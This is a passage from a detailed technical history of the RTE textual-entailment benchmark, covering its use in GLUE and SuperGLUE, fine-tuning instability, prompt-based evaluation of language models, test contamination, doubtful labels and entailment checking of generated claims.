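| RTE-1 | 567 | 800 |
| RTE-2 | 800 | 800 |
| RTE-3 | 800 | 800 |
| RTE-5 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 2,767 | 3,000 |

The GLUE paper gives rounded figures of 2,500 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) gives 277 development pairs, which leaves 2,490 of the 2,767 for training. These totals are consistent with GLUE using the four old test sets as its test set and a tenth of the old development pairs as its development set. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) lists 2,491 training pairs and 278 development pairs, each one higher, possibly because the counts included each file's header line.

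Competitors uploaded their answers to a website for scoring. Nobody had published the correct test answers for four of GLUE's nine tasks, but RTE's were public, so a dishonest competitor could have looked them up.

The merged task has two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed". RTE-1, RTE-2 and RTE-3 had already used two labels in their main contests, so the change affected only RTE-5, where about 420 unknown pairs and 180 contradicted pairs out of 1,200 became "not entailed". The score therefore does not measure whether a system can distinguish a text that refutes a claim from one that merely fails to support it. MultiNLI, which has three labels, still tested this elsewhere in GLUE.

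GLUE also gives one accuracy figure for all 3,000 test pairs, so a reader cannot see whether a system did well on question answering and badly on information extraction, as many earlier systems had. The four merged sets differ in text length and in how well word overlap predicts the answer, so a system trained on all of them at once gets conflicting evidence about how much overlap should count.

### From 59% to 93%

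Because the test pairs are the old ones, the results of the original contests give a scale for the new scores. Weighting each year's figure by its number of test pairs gives these averages:

| | Accuracy on the four test sets |
|---|---|
| Counting shared words | 57.4% |
| Median system of each year | 59.5% |
| Best system of each year | 71.8% |

Wang and colleagues tested 17 neural networks when they launched GLUE, and these scored between 50.1% and 59.2% on RTE. Only four scored higher than counting words would have. The networks had no features designed for entailment, and 2,490 pairs were too few for them to learn much about it.

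Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | RTE test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best of the 17 networks in the GLUE paper | 59.2% |
| 2018 | GPT, OpenAI's first language model of that name | 56.0% |
| 2018 | BERT | 70.1% |
| February 2019 | BERT, trained on MultiNLI before RTE | 80.1% |
| May 2019 | MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on many tasks together | 85.1% |
| July 2019 | Best systems on the leaderboard | 86.3% |
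| October 2019 | T5, a much larger Google model | 92.5% |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa, from Microsoft | 93.2% |
| | Human estimate | 93.6% |

BERT did much better than earlier systems on most of GLUE, but its 70.1% on these pairs is slightly below the 71.8% for the winners of the old contests. The comparison favours the contests, because it takes a different winner each year and the 2006 winner had some 200,000 extra training examples. Still, BERT alone did no better on these pairs than the best feature-based systems of a decade earlier. RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer and on more text, improved the results much more. Dodge and colleagues list it at 86.6% on the development pairs in 2019.

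Nangia and Bowman (2019) produced the human estimate in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired workers through an online platform and gave them short instructions and 20 practice pairs with answers. Workers who got fewer than 65% of these right could not continue, although they could change an answer after seeing the correct one. Five workers then labelled each of 500 pairs drawn at random from the test set. The majority answer matched the gold standard for 93.6% of the pairs. Where all five workers agreed, it matched for 97.4%, while BERT scored 73.0% on those pairs.

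The 93.6% is the accuracy of a majority vote among five workers. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Real workers tend to find the same pairs difficult, so the average worker was probably right more than 80% of the time, but we cannot tell from the figure how well one person would do. Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative because the workers had so little training. But the original organisers had discarded most pairs on which people disagreed, which makes a high human score more likely.

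*SuperGLUE* quotes this estimate as its human score for RTE. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that the human baselines in SuperGLUE are too unreliable to support claims that a model outperforms people. One reason for caution about the RTE score is its sample of 500 pairs, which gives 93.6% a margin of error of about 2.1 points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 91.5% to 95.7%. The scores of T5 and DeBERTa both fall in this range, so this evidence does not establish when a model first outperformed people on RTE.

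By July 2019 the best system already averaged 88.4 on GLUE, compared with 87.1 for people. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) therefore assembled SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks, most of them chosen from about 30 proposals from other researchers. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but current systems could not. They kept only the two hardest GLUE tasks, RTE and one about what a pronoun refers to.

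The SuperGLUE paper reported that accuracy on RTE had risen from about 56% at GLUE's launch to 86.3%, a larger gain than on almost any other task, but was still well below the human estimate. It predicted that the remaining gap would be difficult to close, but T5 closed most of it within months. The paper says that the RTE data is the same as in GLUE, so the 300 test pairs in its table are presumably a misprint for 3,000. SuperGLUE's new rules required competitors to use only the versions of the datasets that it distributed.

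### Why a small training set tested transfer

Wang and colleagues had included small datasets in GLUE on purpose. A network cannot learn English from 2,490 pairs alone, so it has to use knowledge learned from other data, an approach researchers call transfer. Wang and colleagues expected that systems trained separately on each task would eventually become uncompetitive.

A comparison with MultiNLI suggests how much the size of the training set mattered. The human scores on the two tasks are similar, at 93.6% for RTE and about 92% for MultiNLI, but BERT scored about 16 points lower on RTE. Nangia and Bowman also trained BERT on smaller samples of both:

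| Training pairs | BERT on RTE | BERT on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61.5% | 61.8% |
| 1,000 | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| 5,000 (for RTE, all 2,490) | 69.2% | 76.4% |
| All (2,490 and 393,000) | 70.1% | 86.7% |

The two scores are almost equal when the training sets are equally small, so most of the gap seems to come from the amount of data. But random guessing is right half the time on RTE and only a third of the time on MultiNLI, which has three possible answers, so BERT learned more from 1,000 MultiNLI pairs than from 1,000 RTE pairs. The RTE pairs, with their varied sources and longer texts, were probably also harder to learn from.

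Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, tried to supply the missing experience. They took models that had already learned from large amounts of plain text, trained them on a second task with plenty of labelled examples, and only then trained them on RTE. For each combination with BERT they did this 20 times and reported the best result. These are the accuracies on the RTE development pairs:

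| Task before RTE | BERT | GPT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 58.1% | 50.9% |
| Recognising questions with the same meaning | 74.7% | 62.8% | 52.0% |
| SNLI | 80.1% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MultiNLI | 83.4% | 67.9% | 56.3% |
| Detecting sentences with swapped words | 59.6% | 66.1% | 54.5% |

Training on MultiNLI before RTE raised BERT's score on the test pairs from 70.1% to 80.1% and GPT's from 56.0% to 69.1%. ELMo, an older kind of model, gained only about two points. For BERT, the benefit depended on how closely the earlier task resembled RTE. Training it first to detect swapped words lowered its score, so the amount of extra training alone did not explain the gains. GPT improved after training on the same task. Phang and colleagues suggest that GPT, unlike BERT, had not been trained to summarise its input for a single decision, so any classification task would help it.

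Once BERT had been trained on MultiNLI, the RTE training pairs hardly mattered. With only 1,000 of them, it scored 82.7%, less than a point below its score with all 2,490. Without MultiNLI, it scored 69.0% with the same 1,000 pairs.

The gain could have come from shortcuts as well as from inference, because MultiNLI encourages networks to accept any hypothesis whose words all occur in the text. But this shortcut cannot explain a score of 80%, since counting words gives only about 57% on the RTE test pairs. In SuperGLUE, training BERT on MultiNLI before RTE raised its RTE score from 71.6% to 79.0%. It also raised the model's score from 23 to 38 on a set of diagnostic pairs that Wang and colleagues had written to limit superficial clues. On that scale, guessing scores 0, people scored 77 and a perfect system scores 100. The model had therefore learned something more general than patterns specific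 to one dataset.

Phang and colleagues also compared training a model on the two tasks one after the other with training it on both at once. GPT scored 70.4% on the RTE development pairs when trained on MultiNLI first and 68.6% when trained on both together. They preferred the first method, but the difference is only five pairs out of 277. Both methods were far better than training on RTE alone, which gave 54.2% in this experiment.

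Bowman and colleagues' network, trained on SNLI, did not score competitively on RTE-3 in 2015. The models of 2018 had already learned a great deal from plain text, which probably helped them apply what they learned from MultiNLI to unfamiliar material.

### Scores that depended on a random seed

Phang and colleagues accidentally tested BERT on RTE twice under the same conditions. They reported one set of scores for training on all the data and another for training on at most 5,000 examples per task, but RTE has fewer than 5,000 training pairs, so its two set-ups were identical. Each figure was the best of 20 runs, yet BERT scored 70.0% in one set-up and 74.0% in the other. When trained first on MultiNLI, it scored 83.4% both times.

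The variation came from chance. To fine-tune BERT for a new task, researchers add a small layer that turns its output into an answer, then adjust the whole network on the task's examples. The new layer starts with random values, and the network sees the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both.

Dodge and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks. For RTE they combined 25 sets of starting values for the new layer with 25 orders of the training pairs, making 625 runs, and changed nothing else. Accuracy on the development pairs had a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Many runs failed and ended close to 53%, the score for always giving the more common answer. Starting values and order mattered about equally, although the new layer holds 0.0006% of the network's parameters.

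The best of the 625 runs scored 77.3%, about seven points more than earlier papers had reported for BERT. XLNet, a newer model, scored 83.8%, which is more than 13 points above the earlier BERT figures but only 6.5 above Dodge and colleagues' best run. The second comparison isn't fair either, because nobody had given XLNet 625 attempts. Dodge and colleagues concluded that comparing reported scores alone can be misleading.

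The best of many runs is also partly lucky on the particular pairs that researchers use to choose it. With 277 development pairs, each pair is worth 1/277, or 0.36 percentage points. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 277) = 0.054

or about 5 points either way. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, showed that the danger is real. They split the development pairs of the small GLUE tasks in half, chose the best run on one half and tested it on the other. As the number of runs grew, the score on the first half kept rising, but beyond a certain point the score on the second half fell. They recommended five or ten runs.

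Mosbach and colleagues found that the instability came from adjusting the network too few times during training, whereas most researchers had blamed the small number of training examples. They cut the training sets of three other GLUE tasks to 1,000 examples each. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed. When they adjusted the network as many times as they would have with the full training set, the failures almost disappeared, though accuracy was still lower than with all the data.

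Both groups traced much of the problem to a missing step in Adam, the method that decides how far to adjust the network each time. Adam relies on running averages that start at zero and are therefore misleading at first. To correct for this, the original method multiplies the size of adjustment number t by

√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

The version that came with BERT left the correction out, and popular software libraries copied it. The omission makes the early adjustments too large:

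| Adjustment | Correction factor | Size without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.15 | 6.5 times too large |
| 100th | 0.31 | 3.2 times too large |
| 467th | 0.61 | 1.6 times too large |

Three passes through the RTE training set, at 16 pairs per adjustment, take about 467 adjustments, so all of them are too large. Three passes through MultiNLI take about 74,000, and the factor is close to 1 for nearly all of them, which is why the same omission did little harm on large datasets.

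In the failed runs, Mosbach and colleagues found, the signal that tells the network how to change had almost vanished before it reached the lower layers. Only the top layers changed much, and the network never got beyond guessing. The remedy they proposed was to restore the correction and make 20 passes through the data instead of three. They compared it with the usual method and with Mixout, an earlier remedy that keeps returning some of the network's values to what they were before fine-tuning. Each row covers 25 runs on RTE:

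| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 50.9% | 4.5 | 67.5% |
| Mixout | 65.3% | 7.9 | 74.4% |
| Correction and 20 passes | 67.3% | 2.7 | 71.1% |

The usual method's average score was lower than the score for always giving the same answer. Mixout had the best single run, so a researcher who reported only the best result would choose it, but someone who could do only one run would do better with the method Mosbach and colleagues proposed.

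Zhang and colleagues found that without the correction, 48% of 50 runs on RTE scored below 55%. With the correction in place, they tried further remedies, using 20 runs for each:

| Method, with the correction | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes through the data | 69.5% | 2.5 |
| More passes | 72.3% | 1.9 |
| Resetting the top layers before training | 72.6% | 1.6 |
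| Resetting and more passes | 73.1% | 1.3 |
| MultiNLI first, then three passes | 81.8% | 1.7 |

They suggest that resetting helps because the top layers have become too specialised in the task BERT was first trained on. These figures come from only about 139 pairs, half the development set, so small differences between the remedies mean little. The 12-point gain from MultiNLI is much larger than any of the others. Better training could make BERT's results on RTE reliable, but it could not replace what the model learned from hundreds of thousands of other entailment pairs.

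### One average for nine tasks

GLUE and SuperGLUE rank systems by the plain average of their task scores, so RTE counts as much as a task with 391,000 test examples, and a method that helps only on RTE can move a system up the ranking. Phang and colleagues took first place on GLUE in February 2019 with additional training that raised BERT's average from 80.4 to 81.8. RTE accounted for about 1.1 of the 1.4 points, and scores on several other tasks stayed the same or fell. The choice of random seed can have a similar effect. Dodge and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.9 points in RTE scores across seeds, and a change of that size moves the GLUE average by almost 0.8.

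The average also made the comparison with people look more decisive than it was. The best system in July 2019 led the human estimate by 1.3 points overall, but the best score on RTE was still seven points below the human one. People had done particularly badly at deciding whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. Nangia and Bowman had found it hard to write brief instructions that matched the dataset's labels, whereas the models could learn its conventions from 364,000 examples. MT-DNN led people by about 11 points on this task, which adds 1.2 points to the gap in the average. This lead reflects the models' exposure to the labels more than a better understanding of the questions.

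Similarly, on SuperGLUE in January 2021, DeBERTa's average of 90.3 passed the human average of 89.8, although its RTE score was still slightly below the human estimate.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) raises a broader objection to the word "general" in GLUE's name. It criticises the idea that success on a particular collection of tasks shows progress towards language understanding as a whole. Researchers had come to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress in the field, although its makers had assembled it from datasets that happened to exist. Poliak makes the related point that most of GLUE and SuperGLUE consists of repackaged test corpora, which are samples of text not arranged to isolate one difficulty at a time. He recommends entailment datasets that each target a specific linguistic phenomenon.

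Wang and colleagues had anticipated some of these complaints. In the SuperGLUE paper, they explain that they weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. The GLUE website also shows the score for each task beside the average, so readers can see where a gain came from. These points answer the complaint about weighting better than the complaint about generality, since no way of combining the nine scores can measure abilities that none of the tasks tests.

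GLUE also came with the diagnostic pairs, which are close to what Poliak asks for. Wang and colleagues based them partly on FraCaS and labelled each with the phenomena it tests, such as double negation. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second does not entail the first. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so word overlap doesn't show which one entails the other. Programs that saw only H did no better than chance on these pairs. Wang and colleagues warned that the pairs were meant for analysing errors and that scores on them would not predict general performance.

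The diagnostic scores did not count towards the GLUE average. In mid-2019, the best average was already above the human one, but the best diagnostic score was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Models had improved on double negation but were still near or below chance on words like "no" and "every", which reverse the direction of an inference.

SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic pairs but dropped MultiNLI. Competitors now had to label the pairs with their RTE models, which could output only two labels, so Wang and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" in the diagnostic set too. Only one SuperGLUE task still separated the two labels, a set of short texts with 250 training examples.

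## 2020 to 2026: large language models and the checking of generated text

The systems that came close to human accuracy on RTE had all learned from its 2,490 training pairs. In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on the task without training it on the pairs. The researchers wrote the task out as text, called a prompt, and had the model continue it.

### RTE as a prompt

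*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, gives the prompt format. The prompt consists of T, the word "question", H, "True or False?" and the word "answer", in that order. "True" stands for "entailed" and "False" for "not entailed". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a tester can take whichever of "True" and "False" is more probable as the model's answer.

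In the paper's example, T is about a bet on the existence and mass of the top quark, "an elementary particle discovered in 1995". H states that the top quark is the last of the six kinds of quark that the standard model of physics predicts. The right answer is "False", because T mentions neither the standard model nor the other quarks. But the prompt is worded as a question about the world, so a physicist would probably accept H, answer "True" and be marked wrong, because the right answer in RTE depends on whether H follows from T.

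Examples can make up for an unclear question. In the few-shot setting, 32 training pairs with their answers came before the pair to be judged, and the model's parameters stayed the same. These are the results on the test pairs, with two figures from the original contests for comparison:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counting shared words | 57.4% |
| GPT-3 with 32 examples in the prompt | 69.0% |
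| BERT, trained on the RTE pairs | 71.7% |
| Best system of each original contest, averaged | 71.8% |
| Best trained system in 2020 | 92.5% |

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that the model did nearly as well on RTE with 32 examples as BERT had with 2,490. Only the largest version of GPT-3 was convincingly better than chance. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, when it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, so the paper suggested that the model might be generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. The paper concluded that inference was still very difficult for language models.

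They found the same on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset with three labels whose hypotheses people wrote to fool existing models. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33%, which is chance. On the hardest part of the data, the largest version scored almost halfway between chance and the best fine-tuned system.

### Misleading instructions

A person who gets a clear instruction should do better than one who gets a wrong one. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested whether this holds for language models. They wrote more than 30 templates, which are prompts with gaps for T and H, and sorted them into five kinds:

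| Kind of template | Example of the words added to T and H |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A cooking tip about boiling bonito flakes |
| Empty | None |

In every case the correct answer was "yes" for an entailed pair and "no" for any other, so a model that followed a misleading template would do badly. One of the researchers labelled 30 training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. A model that judged paraphrase instead of entailment would answer "yes" once and "no" 29 times, and be right on about 14 of the 30.

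Webson and Pavlick tested models ranging from 235 million parameters to GPT-3 on the RTE development pairs, with between 0 and 256 examples. Given at least four examples, every model did as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Most models did worse with one of the two kinds of misleading template, but which kind varied by model. Empty templates usually produced much worse results than the rest.

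Without examples, only the T0 models did much better than chance. Their developers had trained them to follow instructions for many tasks, though not for inference. T0++, the version trained on the most data, scored 78% both with a prompt about whether H was justified and with the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?" Nearly all the sentences are grammatical, so a model that followed the second prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. When the prompt contained a remark about how annoying inflections are, T0++ still scored 72%.

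These figures are for individual templates. On average across each group of templates, T0++ did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind when it had no examples. Each figure of 78% also has a margin of error of about 5 points. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can score well on RTE without following the instruction, but weaker evidence that the instruction had no effect.

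The answer words mattered more than the templates. After 32 examples, the smallest model's median accuracy was 22 percentage points higher when "yes" meant entailed than when "no" did. Models that had to answer "cat" for entailed and "dog" for not entailed often failed to reach 60% accuracy even after 64 examples. They learned faster from a pointless question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper question answered with "cat" or "dog", although a person who knew the code would find the second version easy.

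The format of the prompts may have been enough to suggest the task, whatever the wording of the template, because two passages followed by a choice between "yes" and "no" resemble many questions about whether one passage supports the other. This explanation is more likely than the possibility Webson and Pavlick considered, that the models ignored the templates, because some templates worked better than others.

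The way a prompt tells a model to work towards its answer can greatly affect its accuracy. *DiPT* (2024) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, on RTE. The model scored 67% with a plain question and 69% when told to think step by step. Asking it to rephrase the question first lowered the score to 53%, while asking it to explain whether each possible answer could be right raised it to 80%.

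A tester can also reverse the instruction to check that a model follows it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests 29 models on what follows from sentences such as "Savir must be at the party". Some prompts ask whether a conclusion is true and others whether it is false, so the right answer changes from "yes" to "no". A model that guesses the task from the sentence and the conclusion alone cannot get both versions right.

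### From model reports to compression tests

By late 2024, developers had largely stopped reporting inference scores for new models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that the GPT-3 paper was the only major release paper to include any. They mention only GPT-3's ANLI result, although the GPT-3 paper also reports RTE. To find out whether developers had given up a useful test, they tested six base models from the Llama and Mistral families on five inference datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI but not RTE. Base models have learned from plain text but have had no further training in following instructions.

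Most scores were poor without examples, improved sharply with one and levelled off at around ten. The largest models reached 80% to 90% on some of the datasets but no more than 70% on ANLI. Larger models nearly always beat smaller ones from the same family, so the datasets were still useful for comparing models. They were less useful for tracking a small model's progress during training. An 8-billion-parameter model that the group trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS.

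Researchers now use RTE mainly to test methods that make models smaller or less expensive to train. Its 277 development pairs take little time to run. Others use it to check that a model keeps its general abilities after they change one of its stored facts, as in *HiEdit* (2026), or remove something it has learned, as in *ZeroUnlearn* (2026).

Pruning is one such method. It sets a large share of a model's parameters to zero, which can save memory and computation. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares ways of removing 70% of the parameters of Llama-2-7B. The table sets the RTE results beside those on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

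| Version of Llama-2-7B | ARC-Easy | RTE | RTE pairs right (of 277) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 75.6% | 63.5% | 176 |
| Magnitude | 28.6% | 53.4% | 148 |
| Wanda | 31.0% | 52.7% | 146 |
| SparseGPT | 44.6% | 53.1% | 147 |
| ALPS | 53.3% | 53.4% | 148 |
| ELSA | 56.2% | 54.2% | 150 |
| ETAPS | 61.7% | 53.1% | 147 |

On the science questions, the best method scores 33 points higher than the worst. On RTE, all six pruned models score within four pairs of each other, and within four pairs of the 146 that always answering "entailed" would get right. The pruned models have probably lost whatever ability the unpruned model had on this task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports the same pattern, with several pruned versions scoring exactly 52.71%, or 146 pairs. It reports 62.8% for the unpruned model, two pairs lower than in the table.

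Such papers usually rank methods by an average over several tasks, which hides how few pairs are involved. *AutoAssumption* (2026) reports an average of 55.3% over seven tasks for its new pruning method and 55.0% for an earlier one. The new method's net gain, summed over the seven tasks, is 2.0 points. RTE accounts for 1.1 of those points, a difference of three pairs.

The differences are often just as small in work on fine-tuning. LoRA, a popular method, leaves a model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *FIM-LoRA* (2026) proposes a way to distribute the added parameters across the model. Its method scores 85.44% on RTE, and a random distribution scores 85.08%. The difference of 0.36 points is one pair in the development set.

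*FIM-LoRA* also reports that another method, AdaLoRA, collapsed on RTE, which lowered its average over eight GLUE tasks to 85.3, compared with 88.7 for ordinary LoRA. The paper attributes the collapse to the small training set but gives its size as 872 pairs, about a third of the real number. In *Automatic Rank Allocation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary LoRA scores 87.4% and another variant scores 88.2%. The standard deviations over five seeds are almost as large as the gap between them.

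*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) presents a method that could in principle learn more than a simpler one but did no better on RTE and three other small GLUE tasks. The paper's explanation is that the simplest adaptation already performs almost as well as training the whole model on these tasks, which leaves no room to show an advantage.

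RTE is more useful for comparing methods whose performance differs a lot. Some methods save memory by estimating how to adjust a model from its outputs alone, without backpropagation, the usual calculation that works backwards through every layer. *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests such methods on OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model. An established method scores 60.4% on RTE, the paper's new method scores 69.4%, and LoRA with backpropagation scores 83.4%. Even with only three seeds and standard deviations of up to 3.3 points, the order is fairly clear. *AIM-ZO* (2026) compares two memory-saving methods on a smaller model and reports scores of 65.1% and 67.5%. The second has a standard deviation of 3.2 points over five seeds, so the RTE scores alone do not show which method is better.

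Researchers have also extended the task to more languages. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a Turkish benchmark that uses passages sampled from newspapers and academic texts. Native speakers wrote the hypotheses, sometimes by changing only a name, date or number. The benchmark was meant to follow the spirit of the PASCAL challenges, but writing hypotheses on request is closer to SNLI's method and may introduce some of the same artefacts.

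### Doubtful labels

Once a model gets about nine pairs in ten right, errors in the gold standard begin to matter. *DiPT* reports a test in which GPT-4 judged 100 RTE pairs and disagreed with the label on 10. The researchers and other language models then judged those 10 pairs. They all rejected the label in 3 cases, all accepted it in 2, and were divided on the other 5.

If these figures are typical, between 3% and 8% of the labels are doubtful, and a model that scored 97% might be no better than one that scored 93%. The sample is small, though, and the method misses any label that both GPT-4 and the annotators got wrong.

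The paper's only printed example also raises doubts about the standard the judges applied. T reports that Côte d'Ivoire's president, Laurent Gbagbo, had promulgated new election laws, and H is that Gbagbo lives in Côte d'Ivoire. GPT-4 recommended changing the gold-standard label of entailment, but it had been prompted to judge whether H was a "strict entailment" of T. The RTE organisers required only that a reader would infer that H is most likely true. The label is right by that definition, because most readers would assume that a president lives in the country he governs.

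Translation adds errors of its own. *ltzGLUE* (2026), a Luxembourgish benchmark, started from a machine translation of the RTE pairs, then used one OpenAI model to improve the wording and another to check the labels. The second model judged nearly 10% of the labels wrong. Some of these cases may be mistranslations, and others may be mistakes by the model. *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak benchmark, relabelled 1,660 translated test pairs by hand because its researchers had no access to the original test labels, although the organisers of the first contests had published theirs.

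Other inference datasets have worse problems. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-examined two datasets that test whether models can translate sentences into logic, one of which also has inference labels. It found annotation errors in about 42% of the items in each. Correcting these errors raised the measured accuracy of language models by 11 to 23 points.

Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI answers marked as mistakes by Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, and found some room for interpretation in every case. Other researchers had collected 100 judgements per pair for a subset of the data. In one of these pairs, the speaker concedes that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of the 100 people, 69 chose contradiction, the official label, and 31 chose neutral, as the model did.

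Madaan and colleagues replaced the official labels with the majority answers, which changed about a third of the MultiNLI labels in the subset. The largest model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7%, and the 70-billion-parameter version's rose from 57.7% to 67.5%. The subset is harder than MultiNLI as a whole, so its share of changed labels is a poor guide to the rest of the data.

Since people vary in their labels, Madaan and colleagues also compared the spread of human answers with the probabilities that a model gives to the three labels. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap:

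JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

For the pair about Cuba, a model that put all its probability on "neutral" would have a divergence of 0.48 from the human answers, and one that split it equally between "neutral" and "contradiction" would have a divergence of only 0.03, although neither model clearly favours the official label. Larger models came closer to the human distributions but were still much further from them than one group of people was from another.

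### Pairs that models may have seen

Large language models learn from web text, and copies of the RTE data have been available on the web for years. A model trained on a test pair and its answer could reproduce the answer instead of inferring it from the pair.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, looked for such contamination in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data is secret. They gave a model the dataset's name and the T and label of one pair, and asked it to write H exactly as it appeared in the dataset. To check the method, they trained GPT-3.5 on some RTE pairs. One T states that twelve of Jupiter's moons are relatively small and were probably captured by the planet. Before this training, GPT-3.5 produced a long paraphrase of T. Afterwards it produced the exact H, "Jupiter has twelve moons", which anyone would be unlikely to guess word for word.

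Golchin and Surdeanu then tested the ordinary models on ten training pairs and ten development pairs. GPT-4 came very close to the original hypothesis for at least two of the training pairs but for none of the development pairs. GPT-3.5 did so for neither set. Having seen the training pairs is a lesser problem, since competitors had always been free to use them. But ten pairs are too few to show that the models had not seen the development set. If GPT-4 could have reproduced one development pair in ten, a sample of ten would have missed all of them about a third of the time. A model may also remember a label without being able to reproduce the pair. Golchin and Surdeanu did not try the 3,000 test pairs.

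Madaan and colleagues had trained two models themselves, so they could search the training data directly. They marked test items that shared runs of eight tokens with the training data, then compared scores with and without the marked items. This marked large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI, but leaving them out barely changed the scores, probably because the texts of these pairs come from public sources, so the training data can contain T without H or the label. The same is true of RTE, whose texts come from the news. However, the result for these two models does not carry over to models trained on other data.

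Writing new pairs avoids memorisation for a while, but the pairs can still contain shortcuts unless their makers work to keep them out. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) used Wikipedia texts, excluding any that shared a run of 13 tokens with the public training data of the language model OLMo 2. Language models then wrote hypotheses in two styles, one imitating MultiNLI and one avoiding its artefacts. A classifier trained only on MultiNLI hypotheses, without the texts, labelled 65.5% of the imitations correctly, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI itself. On the other style it scored 41.9%, closer to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

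### Checking a claim against its source

Language models often write fluent statements that their sources do not support. Checking for such statements is an entailment task, with the source as T and the model's statement as H. This created a new use for the general entailment engine that the founders had imagined in 2004.

An example comes from *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024). In shortened form, the source reports that the British government and the National Health Service (NHS) have set up a coronavirus isolation facility at Arrowe Park Hospital for British people returning from Wuhan on a special flight. It adds that several countries have started to evacuate citizens and diplomats. The first claim below is from the dataset, and the others are invented to show what a checker has to reject:

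| Claim (H) | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The NHS and the government set up an isolation facility at Arrowe Park Hospital | Yes | T states this in a different order |
| The facility is for foreign diplomats | No | T mentions diplomats, but the facility is for British people |
| The returning passengers have coronavirus | No | Isolation may be only a precaution |
| The facility is at a hospital in England | Yes, with background knowledge | T does not name the country |

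A program that counts shared words may accept the second claim. Whether to accept the last claim depends on how much background knowledge the user wants to allow, as it did in 2005. The check tests only whether the source supports a claim, so a faithful summary of an incorrect source will pass.

The dataset labelled the first claim as unsupported. A language model gave it a 0.99 probability of being supported, and experts agreed that the label was wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* gives similar examples from three other datasets for checking generated text. A good checker is marked wrong when it judges such items correctly, so its measured accuracy can be too low.

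Early attempts to use NLI models as checkers did poorly. *SummaC* (Laban et al., 2022) explained that the models had learned from pairs of single sentences but now received whole documents as T. Laban and colleagues split the document and its summary into sentences, had the model score each document sentence against each summary sentence, and combined the scores. On six datasets of summaries, their best version reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) of 74.4%, 5 points better than earlier methods.

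Comparing single sentences fails when a claim combines facts from more than one sentence, such as a total of the casualties from several bombings, because no single sentence entails the claim. Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, *MiniCheck*, on artificial examples that required combining sentences in this way. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost, which explains why specialised entailment models have remained in use alongside general ones.

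The same check can test citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao et al., 2023) used an NLI model to decide whether the passages cited for a statement entail it. On one set of questions requiring long answers, even the best systems lacked full citation support for half of what they wrote.

In more recent work, general language models often act as the judge. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) compares 14 configurations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models on legal citations. It reports recall, the share of target cases that a model finds, and the false-positive rate, the share of other citations that it wrongly marks as target cases:

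| Model | Recall, easy cases | Recall, hard cases | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.4% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
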